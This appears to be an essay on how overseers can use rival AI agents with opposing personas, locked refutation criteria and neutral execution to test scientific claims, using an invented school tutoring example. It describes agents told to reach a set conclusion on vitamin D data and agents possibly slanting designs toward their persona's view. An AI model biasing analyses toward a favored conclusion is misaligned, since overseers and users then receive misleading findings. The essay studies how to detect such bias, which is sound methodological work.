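*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that AI agents make new experiments more urgent. When an agent writes software, running the program exposes mistakes, so each revision leaves fewer programs that could be right. Each time an agent reanalyzes a fixed dataset, however, it can add another plausible explanation. Only an experiment for which these explanations predict different results can rule any of them out. Fa and Culjak conclude that an agent's findings in the empirical sciences should count as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them.

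Their demonstration is less convincing than their argument. They gave two agents the same US health survey and told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. The first agent found that depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, were 0.045 points lower for every 10 units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second found them 0.005 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.050 to 0.060. That interval contains the first agent's estimate, so the results don't contradict each other. The prompts also specified many of the choices, such as whether to use the survey's weights.

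Fa and Culjak propose that every claim from an agent should come with the best available attempt to refute it. In the past, researchers under pressure to publish had little time for such attempts, but agents now need almost no time or money to make them. This is true of new analyses but not of most new experiments. Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, a 2025 system in which agents design a series of tests that could refute a hypothesis. They note that POPPER runs all of these tests on existing databases.

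They also suggest that an agent can critique its own claims. But an agent that favors a conclusion may choose tests that the conclusion will easily pass, while an opponent has more reason to choose a hard test.

### How human rivals have worked together

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called experiments that opponents design together "adversarial collaboration." Under his rules, as the University of Pennsylvania's *Adversarial Collaboration Project* describes them, the opponents first state each other's positions fairly. They then design a test that both consider fair and capable of changing their minds, and publish the results together whoever turns out to be right. A neutral third party usually runs the experiment and analyzes the data, according to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How adversarial collaboration makes better science better scientists*.

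Researchers who disagree can catch a biased measure that like-minded researchers would accept. One team with opposing views studied whether political conservatives are more rigid thinkers than liberals. The team decided that the usual scales made conservatives look more authoritarian and discarded all but one of the 50 available tests, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Adversarial collaboration’ makes feuding scholars work together*. They all accepted a measure of how far people change their belief about a statement after seeing evidence that supports it, which PsyPost's *Are conservatives more rigid thinkers* describes as evidence-based belief updating. People who changed their beliefs less counted as more rigid.

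It is less clear whether adversarial collaborations settle disputes. Mayo's *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations* discusses a 2025 article that recommends them as a rigorous way to resolve conflicting findings. But in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 participants from 13 projects, and only about 34% reported that beliefs had changed, while 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said that the results favored the other side, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their views enough.

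Most participants still rated the work above their other research, none rated it below, and 27 of the 29 would consider doing it again. These opinions all came from projects that were finished or nearly so, and researchers whose collaborations collapsed would probably have been less positive. The neutral arbiters offered another reason why so few people conceded. In their experience, the results tended to show that both sides were partly right, in different circumstances.

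In *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman recalls that neither he nor his opponent changed their minds. Once people know a result, he argues, they can easily find a reason why the experiment proved nothing: "You can explain surprises that you could not anticipate." An overseer of AI agents can have each agent state in advance what would count against its position, then apply that rule instead of waiting for the agent to concede.

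### Rival designs from AI agents

The human projects suggest a procedure for agents:

1. The overseer fixes the question, including the population and the estimand, and says which parts of the design the agents may choose.
2. Agents built on different models, some with a persona that expects the effect and some with one that doubts it, write designs without seeing one another's work.
3. Reviewers who don't know which persona produced each design reject any that can't answer the question.
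4. Each agent states which overall result would change its conclusion, and the overseer locks these statements.
5. The overseer draws several of the approved designs at random, with equal numbers from each persona.
6. A neutral party randomly assigns participants to the designs, runs all of them and reports every result.

The random draw prevents anyone from picking the convenient designs. Random assignment of participants ensures that a difference between two designs' results doesn't come from testing different kinds of people. The overseer should also reject any statement in step 4 that no realistic result could trigger, such as one saying that the agent would abandon tutoring only if scores fell by two standard deviations.

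Suppose the school district asks whether tutoring improves mathematics more than the same hours of ordinary lessons. It draws six designs and assigns 400 students to each, half of them to tutoring. The agents have chosen different tests and different times to give them. The results, in standard deviations, are invented:

| Designer's persona | When students took the test | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
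| Hopeful | Within a week | 0.45 |
| Hopeful | Within a week | 0.35 |
| Skeptical | Within a week | 0.25 |
| Hopeful | After three months | 0.15 |
| Skeptical | After three months | 0.05 |
| Skeptical | After three months | −0.05 |

With 200 students in each group, every estimate has a standard error of 0.10, so sampling error alone should give the six estimates a variance of about 0.010. Their actual variance is 0.035. The remaining 0.025 is an estimate of the variance between designs, or a standard deviation of about 0.16. If the designs all had the same true effect, the estimates would spread this widely only about 0.4% of the time.

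The average gain is 0.20. If the overseer treated the six experiments as one large study, the 95% interval would run from 0.12 to 0.28. Allowing for the differences between designs widens it to about 0.00 to 0.40. Suppose the skeptical agents had agreed to accept that tutoring works if the whole interval lay above 0.10, and the hopeful agents had agreed to abandon that claim if it all lay below 0.20. The narrow interval would have met the skeptics' condition, but the wider, correct one meets neither, so the question stays open.

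The hopeful agents' designs gave an average gain of 0.32, and the skeptical agents' designs gave 0.08. This gap suggests slanted design, but six results are too few to establish it, because 4 of the 20 ways to divide them into two groups of three produce a gap at least as large.

### When designs answer different questions

The timing of the test may explain the results better. Gains averaged 0.35 on tests given within a week and 0.05 on tests given after three months. Within each group, the estimates vary no more than expected from sampling error. Tutoring may produce a real gain that fades, in which case all six designs could be accurate and the original question was too vague. The district would then have to decide whether it cares about a gain that lasts only a few weeks.

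The overseer noticed this pattern after seeing the results, so the pattern needs to be tested separately. The district can do this with the method Baribault and colleagues used, by running one experiment that randomizes when each student takes the test and keeps everything else the same.

Vague questions make such disagreements more likely. Landy and colleagues warn that if a hypothesis is underspecified, designers will fill the gaps with their own assumptions. An overseer should therefore check whether the designs differ in timing, population or outcome before concluding that an agent slanted its design. But if the overseer fixed every detail in advance, the designs would no longer be independent, and they would all share any bias in the overseer's choices.

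### The cost of more designs

Using several designs doesn't necessarily require more participants. Suppose the district divides *N* students equally among *J* designs, with half of each group receiving tutoring. If the true effects of the designs vary with a standard deviation of *τ*, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{J} + \frac{4}{N}}$$

With *τ* = 0.16, dividing 2,400 students among six designs gives a standard error of about 0.08. Putting them all into one randomly chosen design gives about 0.16, although a report of that study would include only the sampling error, 0.04. Using six designs therefore halves the real uncertainty, and dividing students among designs is worthwhile whenever the designs differ appreciably.

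Preparing and running each additional design takes extra resources. Online questionnaires and tests of AI models may need few, but a laboratory might need different equipment for each design, and a school trial might need different teachers and materials. Landy and colleagues acknowledge that a small team could have explored many more ideas with the same effort. They recommend the approach mainly for important findings that rest on one established method.

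If the overseer can run only two experiments, the designs should come from agents with opposing personas. Two results are too few for a useful estimate of the spread, and with 400 students in each experiment, the results would have to differ by at least about 0.28 for the difference to be significant. Agreement between them would still be more reassuring than getting the same result from a second run of the first agent's design.

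Automated laboratories could make physical experiments cheaper, and Fa and Culjak expect agents to eventually run the whole process in them. But poor measurement can make new physical data misleading. Ding and colleagues describe A-Lab, an automated laboratory reported to have made dozens of inorganic compounds. Critics later questioned how its products had been identified. Making more samples and identifying them the same way would not have answered that criticism, so a rival design should include a different method of identification.

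### Biases that all the designs share

Comparing designs reveals only the biases that differ between them. Suppose all six tutoring experiments used the program's most experienced tutors, which raised every estimate by 0.10. The true average would be 0.10 instead of 0.20, but the bias would not change the spread between designs. More experiments with the same bias would make the overseer more confident in the inflated estimate.

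AI agents are especially likely to share biases because their models learn from much of the same literature. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents, for example, all measured change with a trend line. Those agents all ran on Claude Code, and agents from several companies might vary more. But Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 critique warning that training models on people's preferences reduces the diversity of the models' ideas, which could limit the variation among agents from all of these companies.

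Opposing personas may not help with this, since a hopeful agent and a skeptical one can overlook the same problem. It would be safer to include at least one design from a human expert who doubts the claim, preferably someone who has worked with the people or materials under study. For example, a teacher might notice that the program's best tutors won't be available to every school, and propose a trial with newly hired ones.
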